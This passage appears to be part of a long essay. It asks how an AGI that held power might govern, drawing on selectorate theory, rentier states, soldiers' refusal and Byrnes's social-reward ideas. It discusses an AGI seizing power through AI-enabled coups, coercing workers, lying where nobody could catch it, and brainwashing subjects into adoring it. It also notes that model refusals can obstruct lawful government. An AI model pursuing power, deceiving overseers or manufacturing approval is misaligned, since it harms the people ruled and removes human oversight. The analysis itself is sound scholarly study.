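Some philosophers and scientists think that invulnerability would damage an AGI's character more deeply. In *Mortal Immortals* (1989), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that many human virtues make sense only for beings with limits. Homer's gods cannot die, so they cannot show courage by risking their lives. Generosity and justice matter so much partly because people need food and other scarce goods to survive. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum discusses Rousseau's claim that kings feel no pity for their subjects because they expect never to be ordinary men. She thinks a sense of shared vulnerability greatly helps compassion but is not strictly necessary for it.

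The argument is stronger for courage than for the virtues that subjects most need in a ruler. An AGI that needed no food could still divide food fairly, and might find this easier than a hungry person would. Even if it could not die, it could have something to lose, such as a friend or the success of its work. Vulnerability is also not enough to make a ruler kind, since every tyrant so far has been able to suffer injury and pain.

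Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio applied a related idea to machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within the range it needs to survive. Man and Damasio propose robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors, which would have to look after themselves in a similar way. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, which they suggest could lead to something like feeling. They also propose an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and those of others, because they do not expect self-concern alone to make it considerate.

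Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023), who include Man and Damasio, go further in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argue that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond with suitable words or expressions. A machine that did this well without being moved by anyone's suffering would resemble a sociopath. They conclude that AI needs artificial vulnerability as a basis for real empathy, but they do not show that a vulnerable machine behaves better than an invulnerable one.

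The proposal could also make matters worse. A robot that must keep its battery charged has a reason to take electricity from a hospital. If it cared less about patients than its designers intended, they would have given it a selfish motive and little to restrain it. Bengio and colleagues warn against giving an AI a drive to preserve itself, which they regard as one of the main routes to conflict with people.

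Sympathy may instead be a separate drive, which doesn't require the one who feels it to be in danger. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, which makes another's distress unpleasant, would work like this. A mother watching her son climb a tree may be frightened even though she is safe on the ground. But she has a body, and may understand his danger partly because she has fallen herself.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied twelve people born unable to feel pain. When they watched videos of injuries with the victims' reactions removed, they tended to rate the pain lower than other people did, though they recognised pain in faces about as well as anyone. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire also rated the pain in the videos higher. Personal experience of pain therefore seems to help people notice that someone is hurt, but they can learn to do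 so in other ways. The study cannot settle what would happen in an AGI, because the participants could still fall ill, grieve and die.

Simulations can separate these conditions more cleanly. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man trained simple agents that had to maintain their own well-being. Some agents could observe a partner's internal state. Others had their own state coupled to the partner's, so that the partner's distress affected them too. Agents helped their partners only when their states were coupled. This suggests that knowing another agent is in need is not enough to make a vulnerable agent helpful. Because all the agents had needs of their own, the experiment doesn't show whether coupling would work without them.

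A better test would add agents that nothing could harm and give some of them the same coupling. If these agents helped as reliably as the vulnerable ones, sympathy would not need a body at risk, at least in simple systems. If they learned to help more slowly, or stopped when helping became costly, Christov-Moore and colleagues would have a stronger case. Researchers could also train agents while they were vulnerable and then make them safe. An emulated ruler would go through the same change, because the person it was copied from would have learned sympathy while vulnerable.

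## Dependence on supporters, soldiers and workers

Even a ruler whom nobody can kill may be disobeyed. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and relies on the people he oppresses for the rest. He estimated that five or six men advise the tyrant directly, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand hold posts under the six hundred. Hume similarly argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that even a despot relies on opinion, because the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them. He gave the example of a Roman emperor, who could force his unarmed subjects to act against their will but had to win over his guards.

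An AGI might be able to replace guards, officials and farmers with machines. It would then no longer depend on people who could refuse its orders or people whose loyalty it had to buy.

### What support costs

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain how the need for support shapes what a government does. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of this group whose backing the leader must keep. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules fix the size of the coalition. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the coalition a few dozen generals and officials.

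The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office because they need office to achieve any other political aim. They can spend money on public goods that benefit everyone, such as national defence and the rule of law. They can also give private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, to people they choose. They keep whatever they do not need to spend.

Suppose that a unit of money spent on public goods is worth *b* to each supporter. If the ruler pays out the same unit in bribes, each member of a coalition of size *W* receives 1/*W*. Public goods are the cheaper way to keep the coalition's support when

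*W* × *b* > 1.

Suppose each coalition member gets *b* = 0.01 from a unit of public goods. A ruler with a coalition of 10 will pay bribes, because a unit of bribes gives each member 0.1. In a coalition of 1,000, each member would get only 0.001 from the bribes, so the ruler will provide public goods. The switch comes at a coalition of 100. These amounts are the same whether the ruler is greedy or generous.

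Most real policies mix the two kinds of spending. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors cite the political scientist Robert Bates's work on farm policy in Africa. Many governments there forced farmers to sell their crops to an official board, usually for less than the world price, and then offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. The governments could direct these subsidies to their supporters, whereas a higher crop price would have helped every farmer.

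The other half of the theory is about loyalty. Supporters hesitate to desert a healthy ruler because someone who helps a rival win has only a *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition, where *S* is the size of the selectorate. In a simplified version where the ruler pays only bribes, let *R* be the yearly budget, *v* what each supporter now gets per year, and δ once again the discount factor. The most a rival can offer each member in his first year is *R*/*W*. A supporter will stay loyal if

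*v* / (1 − δ) ≥ *R*/*W* + (*W*/*S*) × δ*v* / (1 − δ).

Supporters have the most power over a ruler when they are hard to replace. If a ruler has a budget of 100, a coalition of 10 drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, he needs to pay each supporter only about 1 a year and keeps about 90 for himself. If the selectorate consisted of only those ten people, he could replace none of them and would have to give them the entire budget.

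*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how well the theory fits autocracies. Many of them have no meaningful rules for choosing the next ruler, so it is hard to say who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition. This objection weakens statistical tests that compare countries by coalition size, but it affects the reasoning above less, because that reasoning assumes only that rulers must keep some people content and that the number of those people varies.

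### A ruler with nobody to pay

If an AGI could keep power without human help, *W* would be zero. It would have no reason to buy anyone's support, so it could spend the whole budget as it chose, and its policies would depend on what it wanted.

The corruption of rulers who depend on a few cronies is a poor guide to how an AGI that depends on no one would rule. As a ruler's coalition shrinks from 1,000 people to 10, bribes replace public goods, but a ruler with no coalition has no reason to bribe anyone. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) point out that a dictator's loyalists will do the unpleasant work of suppressing opposition only if he rewards them well. An AGI that needed no loyalists would not have to let generals smuggle diamonds or give the telephone company to a supporter's relative.

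But an AGI would also have no voters to please, so it would lose a common reason for providing clean water and schools. Even a politician who doesn't care about the sick may pay for hospitals because voters want them. Thompson's "market for theft" relies on a ruler's interest in what people produce, which an AGI would have, if at all, only while people were worth employing.

Leopold II ruled Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and also owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he had to work with ministers who answered to an elected parliament, and during his reign the country grew richer and gave many more men the vote. The Congo's inhabitants had no say in whether he stayed in power. His agents forced them to collect rubber, took their families hostage, and killed or mutilated people when villages collected too little. Many historians estimate that the population fell by millions.

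Leopold had the same disposition in Belgium and the Congo, so Belgium's institutions probably explain much of his better conduct in Belgium. But the comparison has serious limits. He never visited the Congo, and he and his agents shared the racism of their time. He also still depended on officers and traders, and he gave many of them a commission on the rubber they delivered, which rewarded brutality. Most importantly, he wanted labour that only the Congolese could supply. An AGI that needed neither people's support nor their labour would have no economic reason to enslave them, but it might also have no reason to feed them.

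A kind ruler would also be freer without a coalition to satisfy. A well-meaning king whose throne depends on ten warlords must pay them before he can pay for anything else, and he may have to overlook what they do to their peasants. A social-instinct AGI with a strong and lasting Sympathy Reward could spend everything on its subjects. Few human rulers have done this, partly because those who neglected their backers tended to lose power. Ending this dependence would make both very good and very bad government easier, so the AGI's motives would matter far more than a human ruler's have.

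### Rule without taxpayers

The closest human equivalent is the government of a rentier state, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil or minerals rather than from taxing its citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, uses these states to suggest what might happen if AI produced most of a country's wealth. States' need for educated workers and willing soldiers has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. A government that collected its revenue from AI companies would lose less by letting schools decay or taking rights away.

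Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this danger the "intelligence curse" in a series of essays in 2025. They took the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of some resource-rich countries to have corrupt or repressive governments and poor citizens. Governments and companies invest in people largely because people's work brings them revenue. If AI did the work more cheaply, they might stop investing.

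Redistribution would not fully solve the problem. Governments have had to bargain with citizens because citizens paid for them. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this would reverse the relationship, because people would depend on the state for money and have little to bargain with.

Oil money seems to affect how rulers respond to unrest. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) consider a leader who fears a revolution. He can provide more public goods so that fewer people want to rebel, or restrict the goods that help rebels organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. His choice depends partly on where his money comes from. Closing newspapers and blocking communications disrupts business, which reduces tax revenue but barely affects income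 from oil. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders with natural resources or foreign aid were the best placed to survive revolutionary threats.

Whether oil causes autocracy is less certain. Poor dictatorships may rely on oil because they never developed much else, in which case comparing them with richer democracies would make oil look worse than it is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil promoted autocracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil profits that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, who receives the profits matters much more than whether a country has oil, and the same may be true of AI.

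Scholars also disagree about how rulers use the money. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* quotes Jensen and Wantchekon's view that oil supports authoritarian rule mainly because the ruler can choose who gets the proceeds. The article treats oil as one of several kinds of non-tax government income. It links such income with greater stability in both democracies and dictatorships, and with higher social spending in dictatorships. Kuwait's royal family, for example, gives citizens free healthcare and secure public jobs. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

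These cases count against the idea that a government always neglects people whose taxes it does not need. But oil-rich monarchs still have a reason to keep their citizens quiet, and they employ soldiers who could turn on them. In selectorate theory, such monarchs do not need taxpayers but still need a coalition of supporters. An AGI that ruled through machines would need neither. Kuwait's rulers might stop being generous if they no longer needed a coalition, unless they cared about their citizens.

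Rulers who have escaped this kind of dependence are unlikely to bring it back. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* criticises the common advice that resource-rich states should let citizens oversee the sale of their oil. If a ruler misuses oil money because he does not answer to citizens, he has no obvious reason to start answering to them. An AGI might choose to answer to its subjects out of principle, but they could not force it to.

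### Soldiers who can refuse

Soldiers can bring down a government in a day, much faster than taxpayers can usually influence one. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways human security forces restrain the state. A government that badly mistreats the groups its soldiers come from risks a mutiny or may be left undefended. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Members of the Alpha unit balked, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, and the army cleared the streets under other commanders. Refusal limits a ruler only if enough people refuse and he cannot quickly replace them.

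Machines could end a ruler's dependence on other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a few people might use advanced AI to seize power without the wide cooperation that coups have needed. They worry about AI systems built to obey a particular leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. They are mainly concerned with human plotters, but an AGI that wanted to rule could exploit the same weaknesses, and it could do the work itself without needing another AI to cooperate.

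A reader who commented on the report argued that human plotters who used AI to carry out a coup would depend on the AI instead of on human supporters. They could not easily use people to keep it in check, and it might then take power for itself. A president who replaced his guards with machines would be in a similar position to the Roman emperors whose guards chose their successors. An AGI with human dispositions might face a similar danger if it ruled through AI systems made by others, but less danger if those systems shared its motives.

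Anthropic has tried to make its own models willing to refuse, as human helpers could. Its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, notes that people who seized power illegitimately used to need soldiers, officials and compliant citizens. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude finds itself persuaded that it would be good for one party to gain outsized power, it is meant to treat this as a strong sign that somebody has manipulated it.

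The comparison with soldiers obscures a weakness in this approach, which is that a developer could train a later version of its model to obey. A developer has far more control over what its model will refuse to do than a general has over his soldiers, whose upbringing may have given them scruples he would rather they lacked. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* observes that people usually respect conscientious objection in those with genuine moral commitments, such as doctors and soldiers. Nobody knows whether Claude has such commitments. This may not matter for stopping a coup, as long as the model really does refuse and nobody can easily retrain it. Another weakness is that copies of one model would tend to refuse or obey together, whereas soldiers in the same army have different consciences and may decide differently.

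Refusal can also obstruct a legitimate government. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that the constitution dwells on the danger of concentrated power and largely dismisses the opposite dangers, such as states too weak to act or cooperate. A model that was too quick to see tyranny might refuse to help a government lawfully put down an armed rebellion. Human soldiers make this mistake too, but one soldier's refusal removes only that soldier, while a model's could remove every copy of it.

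### What an AGI would still need from people

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that machines could do all the work an institution needs to survive, and that loyal AGI systems could come to outnumber people. This conclusion follows partly by definition, because the paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. AI is well short of that in October 2026. AI agents write software and draft legal documents, and some drones can steer themselves to a target. But people still staff every army and police force, mine metals, build chip factories, run power stations and replace failed parts in data centres.

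Nobody can say with confidence how long this will last. Thompson cites a survey published in 2024 in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The researchers answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so their dates may be too late. But a government also needs physical work, such as repairing a pump in a flooded basement, and the robots that could do it have improved more slowly than software.

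An AGI that seized power before machines could do this physical work would therefore have to keep some people cooperating. Thompson lists limits on electricity and computing power among the sanctions that a government could impose on a misbehaving AI. Workers could impose much the same limits by stopping work, but some groups would be far more effective than others. If 5 per cent of an AGI's working chips failed each year and it needed only half of its original chips to govern, it could keep governing for more than thirteen years after every chip maker stopped work. If power grid workers stopped, an AGI with only ordinary backup generators might have to shut down within days.

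The workers' influence, like that of a dictator's supporters, would also depend on how hard they were to replace. Ten engineers who alone understood a power station could demand a great deal. If a thousand others could do the same job, the AGI could bribe or threaten each of the ten separately. The engineers would do better if they could organise, so the AGI would have the same reason as a frightened dictator to restrict the press and private communication. It might also be much better than a dictator at noticing that workers were planning a strike.

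A ruler can mistreat people even when he needs their labour. Leopold II relied on Congolese workers to collect rubber, and his regime forced them to do it through violence. An AGI with armed drones could likewise make engineers work at gunpoint. Coercion is less reliable for skilled work, because an unwilling engineer can damage a turbine in ways that a guard would not recognise. But an AGI might recognise the damage, because it might understand the turbine better than the engineer does, which few human guards have been able to do.

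An AGI might behave more like a human dictator while it still needed some people than it would once it needed none. With *b* at 0.01, an AGI that depended on 50 engineers would find bribes cheaper than public goods, since 50 × 0.01 is only 0.5. The engineers might live comfortably behind a fence while everyone else went without. A government that automated gradually could pass through this stage as it went from depending on a broad coalition to depending on nobody, even if no one intended it. Evidence about cronyism in human dictatorships would apply much better to this stage than to full automation.

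People might act before this happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that might slow it. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's view that technology creates possibilities, but people decide whether to pursue them. The expectation of advanced AI could be enough to set off conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

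Jedlička's point about timing makes sense because soldiers and workers can bargain only while a government needs them. If they expect machines to replace them, they have a reason to act early. However, he offers his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, and they do not show that resistance would succeed. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, stresses the competitive pressure to automate. A country that kept human soldiers and officials might fall behind rivals that automated, so even citizens who feared the result might vote for automation.

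The expectation of automation could also give some workers more power before their jobs are automated. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people and firms will invest less in learning a skill once they think a machine will soon have it. Fewer young people might then train as power engineers, and the remaining engineers would be harder to replace and better able to bargain. That would give the AGI a stronger reason to finish automating their jobs.

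## Approval, shame and life among equals

A ruler who needs nobody's labour may still mind what people think of him. In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato's brother Glaucon imagines a shepherd in Lydia who no longer needs to mind, because he has found a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would soon behave like an unjust one. He argues that people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and accept justice only because few are strong enough to be sure of managing it. He makes this argument so that Socrates can answer it, and Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing that injustice ruins the wrongdoer's own soul, whether or not anyone finds out.

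An AGI that could deceive everyone, and that nobody could punish, would in effect wear the ring all the time. If it had behaved well because it feared other people's reactions, it would probably stop. Byrnes has tried to work out what else in a human brain might lead to good conduct.

### How the two rewards work

Byrnes traces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward to a single circuit, which he sketched in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He thinks it involves a few small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has yet found them.

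Suppose Ann sees her friend Ben hit his thumb with a hammer. An innate detector in her brain signals that she is thinking about a person. She associates such a blow with pain, so seeing it makes her feel a weaker version of that pain. Because her brain classes Ben as a friend, she gets a negative reward (Sympathy Reward), which is stronger the more important Ben seems to her. She learns from this much as she would from burning her own finger, and comes to want Ben not to get hurt, as an end in itself. If her brain classed Ben as an enemy, the reward would be positive and his pain would please her.

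The same circuit produces Approval Reward in Ann when Ben is also thinking about her. If she broke his hammer and he is annoyed with her, she finds his annoyance unpleasant. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes much of social life to this reward, including the wish for credit, the fear of blame and the habit of following norms. The reward depends on whose opinion it is. Thirteen-year-olds admire and copy seventeen-year-olds, but may make a show of ignoring forty-year-olds.

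Ann can feel pride even when she is alone. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains this with the example of a spider. Someone who sees a large spider and shuts her eyes does not feel safe, because her brain responds to the belief that a spider is near as well as to the sight of one. Social rewards work the same way. Ann can feel ashamed an hour after a conversation, when she realises that a remark of hers hurt Ben. She can also imagine Ben finding out about something good she has done, and feel a faint version of the pleasure his praise would give her. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing.

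Byrnes thinks these small rewards gradually shape a person's self-image. People tend to picture themselves from the outside, so the desires that others admire come to feel like their own, and the rest feel like lapses. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks and laugh at reading will blame her "addiction" to a book for making her miss a walk. With different friends, she might blame her restlessness for keeping her from the book. Byrnes argues this also affects how people would change themselves if they could. An AGI that could edit its own code might therefore strengthen whatever it was proud of.

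Hume gave a similar account in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wrote that people who care about their reputation constantly consider how they appear to others, and that this habit keeps their sense of right and wrong alive.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes proposes that cultural evolution explains how people handle rules, disputing the common view that they inherit specialised mental machinery for it. If she is right, a social-instinct AGI with the correct reward function might still fail to acquire human norms unless it grew up among people who followed them.

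### The pessimist and the optimist

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (8 July 2026) includes a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist's best evidence is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. An AGI far more capable than the people around it could plan lies they had no chance of detecting, so it would stop picturing this. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can make people of roughly equal power cooperate, since they can catch and shame one another, but would not make a superintelligent system treat people well.

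The optimist argues from the same example that fear of disapproval cannot be Byrnes's main motive. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind. Yet he happily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he is right, even though he knows they will think less of him. On the optimist's reading, he is proud of being honest and correct, and he dislikes falling short of that standard even in private.

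People can also take pride in the imagined approval of someone who does not exist. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes observes that someone might take pride in acting in ways that Jesus or an admired cartoon character would approve of. Such a person has no reason to manipulate the cartoon character into liking them. The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction in which the hero compliments them, and the optimist replies that this is rare.

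The pessimist then retreats to the weaker claim that pride may last for a while without an audience but needs an occasional reminder from real people. He points out that people often start to behave strangely or badly when isolated. Byrnes leaves the question unresolved, although the optimist hopes programmers could remove the need for such reminders.

Byrnes's remarks about ordinary people in *Social drives 2* bear on how long pride might last. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though she knows it can't get out. Similarly, someone who is certain a friend would never learn of a betrayal may still be somewhat reluctant to commit it, because the situation resembles others in which she got caught. Byrnes claims this only for the short term. A dictator who has lied safely for thirty years has had plenty of time to learn the difference, and an AGI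 that thought a thousand times faster than a person could gain as much experience of lying safely within two weeks.

Byrnes largely sides with the optimist, but he thinks pride this robust develops only in a certain kind of set-up. His evidence is mostly introspection by one man, who describes himself as unusually scrupulous about honesty. It shows that a person can feel that his honesty doesn't depend on the risk of getting caught, but not that the feeling is accurate. Byrnes has never lived without that risk either, so he hasn't been able to test the feeling.

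### Two routes to pride

The set-up Byrnes has in mind depends on how the agent came to be proud of its virtues. He describes two routes, which he regards as the ends of a spectrum, using the example of Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine, which leads him to admire other people who know about it. He then takes pride in being someone they would respect.

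Programmers could easily use the person-first route, because they could choose whose approval an AGI would find rewarding. Suppose they choose Hugh. He will sometimes approve because the AGI has been honest and sometimes because it has seemed honest, and the only thing these occasions are sure to have in common is his approval. Byrnes expects an AGI to first learn how to seem honest, since Hugh's immediate reaction depends on appearances. Adam Smith drew the same distinction in 1759, between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it. An AGI that wanted only praise would have no reason to stay honest once it could reliably fool Hugh.

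Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would give the AGI an innate dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things, and hope that these grew into pride in being truthful and clear with other people. He believes his own honesty developed this way. The difficult step is getting from wanting to understand to wanting others to understand. Almost any capable agent wants accurate information, and plenty of dictators have demanded it from their spies while lying to everyone else. Byrnes thinks that in people, some kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others links the two desires, but he says he is still hazy about how. His pessimist calls the scheme a Rube Goldberg plan and doubts that it would survive great power or self-modification.

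Even if the plan worked, an honest AGI would not necessarily be kind. A ruler could truthfully tell its subjects that it did not intend to feed them. Byrnes suggests that compassion can also develop by the desire-first route. People learn from experience that compassionate people are good to have around, so they admire compassion and become proud of showing it. An AGI that had never needed anyone's help would lack this experience. It might have to acquire it early, while it was still weak enough to benefit from others' kindness.

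### What people do when they think nobody can tell

Experimenters have tried to make people's choices untraceable, a weak version of Glaucon's ring. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say, and many still give some away. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) suspected that they did so partly because the experimenters could see. Most of their dictators received an envelope holding ten dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. In private, each took out ten items and sealed the rest in the envelope, so every envelope felt equally thick and not even the experimenters could tell who had taken what. About two-thirds of the dictators left no money, compared with roughly a fifth in an ordinary version of the game (Forsythe and colleagues, 1994).

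This seems to support Glaucon, although about a third of the dictators still gave money when nobody could credit them for it. The size of the effect is also in doubt. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) and Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) found no significant difference when they hid choices from the experimenter. Hoffman's participants may have taken the elaborate envelopes as a sign that the researchers expected them to be greedy.

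Other experiments suggest that a good deal of generosity comes from wanting to avoid looking selfish. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let players who had $10 to divide leave with $9 instead, in which case the other player would never hear about the game. About a third of them took the $9. They could have kept all $10, so they paid a dollar to avoid disappointing somebody. Hardly anyone paid to leave when the other player was never going to find out about the game.

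Researchers have also tested whether pictures of eyes make people behave better. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) put pictures of eyes or flowers above an honesty box for coffee at a British university. In the weeks with eyes, people paid nearly three times as much per litre of milk consumed, which was the measure of how much they drank. Two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found that such pictures did not reliably make people more generous. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) combined studies of antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, and estimated that pictures of eyes reduced it by about a third. Perhaps eyes deter bad behaviour more than they encourage good behaviour, or perhaps studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. If the effect is real, it fits Byrnes's suggestion that a feeling of being observed can influence people even when they know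 that no one is there.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of impunity would do. The participants had spent their lives among people who could catch and shame them, and they returned to those people the same afternoon.

### Equals who push back

Hume thought people would owe kindness but not justice to creatures too weak to resist them, and he gave real examples of such inequality. Europeans, he wrote, had felt so superior to the native peoples of America that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" in dealing with them. This is a problem for Hume's view, because he expected humanity to protect the weak when justice did not apply. His other, more hopeful example is women. Men in many countries had been strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but Hume thought women's charm usually broke up the men's alliance and won women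 a share of society's rights. On this account, people ruled by an AGI that did not fear them might still have some influence over it if it was fond of them.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that equality takes constant work. He surveyed reports on dozens of small societies, many of them hunter-gatherer bands, and found people acting together to stop anyone from dominating the rest. They began with gossip and ridicule. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, for example, when a hunter kills a large animal, his companions complain about how thin it is so that he does not start to think of himself as a chief. If mockery failed, a group might disobey the man, abandon him or, occasionally, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many dominate anyone who tries to rise above them.

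In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm suggested that generations of such punishment favoured people who could control themselves, and so helped produce the human conscience. If so, conscience evolved in a setting where a bully could expect his neighbours to unite against him. An emulation would inherit the conscience but might not live in that setting. The historical claim is hard to check, because the evidence comes from recent peoples and some foragers, such as the fishing societies on the Pacific coast of North America, had hereditary nobles and slaves. The contrast between these fishing societies and the !Kung suggests that people with the same innate drives can live as equals or as masters and slaves, depending on their circumstances.

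### Family, faction and honour

Living among other people also corrupts rulers, because they often enrich the people whose affection they value most. Hodler and Raschky (2014) used satellite images of night-time lights as a rough measure of economic activity in more than 38,000 regions of 126 countries. A region became brighter when somebody born there led the country, especially where political institutions were weak.

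An AGI with no relatives or home town would seem to be free of this temptation. An emulation would not be, since it would remember the scanned person's children and presumably still love them. People without children can show favouritism too. Most popes had no heirs because they were celibate, yet popes gave offices and estates to their nephews for centuries before a papal decree banned the practice in 1692. A social-instinct AGI might similarly favour the engineers who trained it, or the users it talked to most. Byrnes notes that sympathy for one person can lead someone to harm another who is out of sight.

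People also favour their own group when the group is based on something trivial. Tajfel and colleagues (1971) told schoolboys that they preferred the paintings of either Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to divide money between other boys. The schoolboys gave more to members of their own group, although they did not know who those members were. James Madison had warned in 1787 that even fanciful distinctions could start violent conflicts between factions.

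Approval Reward could make such conflicts worse. Byrnes gives an example in a reply to a reader of *Social drives 2*. Carol admires Doris, who values loyalty. Carol can impress Doris by getting angry with Ella for being disloyal, since everyone knows that people get angry about things they care about. Similarly, an AGI that wanted one group's admiration could earn it by persecuting another group that the first group disliked.

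A concern for reputation may also make rulers more warlike. Dafoe and Caughey (2016) compared American presidents from the South, where they expected a stronger culture of honour, with those from elsewhere. Military disputes under Southern presidents were about twice as likely to involve American force and lasted about twice as long. This is suggestive at best, because there have been few presidents and the Southern ones may have differed in other ways. An AGI without equals would have nobody to lose face to, but several competing AGIs might well care about their standing with one another. People seem to feel rivalry most sharply towards those close to them. Tesser and colleagues (1988), cited in a comment on *Social drives 1*, argued that a friend's success at something we care about threatens our self-esteem more than a stranger's.

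### A ruler that makes its own admirers

Powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward influences both sides. The ruler can choose his companions and picks the ones who make him feel good, while they care more than usual about pleasing somebody so important. But a human ruler cannot easily make his subjects sincere, so he may still suspect that a crowd hates him even when it applauds on his orders.

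A superintelligent AGI might be able to remove the doubt. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue imagines one that wants human admiration, brainwashes people into adoring it and then alters their brains so that they can adore it more than any human has adored anything. In a related objection, a reader of another Byrnes post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, argued that the wish for approval keeps people fairly honest because others are hard to fool and people cannot edit their own minds. An AGI might be able to fool others and edit itself, so it could get its reward without deserving it.

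Pride in its own virtues would give an AGI some reason not to manufacture approval. Most people would get little satisfaction from a friend's praise if they had drugged him to obtain it. But people may care less than they think about how they come by praise, and Byrnes himself raises the possibility that everyone will become addicted to sycophantic digital friends. An AGI might also never have to decide outright to brainwash anyone. If it ran the schools and the news, it could make each year's account of its rule slightly more flattering.

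Sympathy Reward has a similar danger. An AGI that wanted only to see people feel pleasure could strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because it leads people to respect what others want and to take pride in doing so. His pessimist fears that the AGI would reach the same result slowly, by shifting social norms until people no longer objected. The optimist answers that an AGI proud of respecting people would notice where the shift was leading and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AGI could look ahead. Byrnes thinks there should be some strength of Sympathy Reward that is useful without overriding everything else, but he does not know what it is.

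### Whom it would count as its own kind

Sympathy and approval can restrain an AGI only if it regards its subjects as beings whose feelings matter. Byrnes calls this the problem of getting the right moral circle. He thinks people recognise one another through innate responses to faces, ways of walking, voices and soft touch. These responses reliably include a person's family and exclude bacteria, but people and cultures differ about the beings in between, and some people care about the feelings of flies.

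An AGI could extend its sympathy too widely. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Byrnes thinks LaMDA did not warrant this sympathy. An AGI ruler that made the same mistake on a larger scale might divert food or electricity from people to machines that only seemed to suffer. If it extended its sympathy too narrowly, it might have as little concern for people as people have for bacteria.

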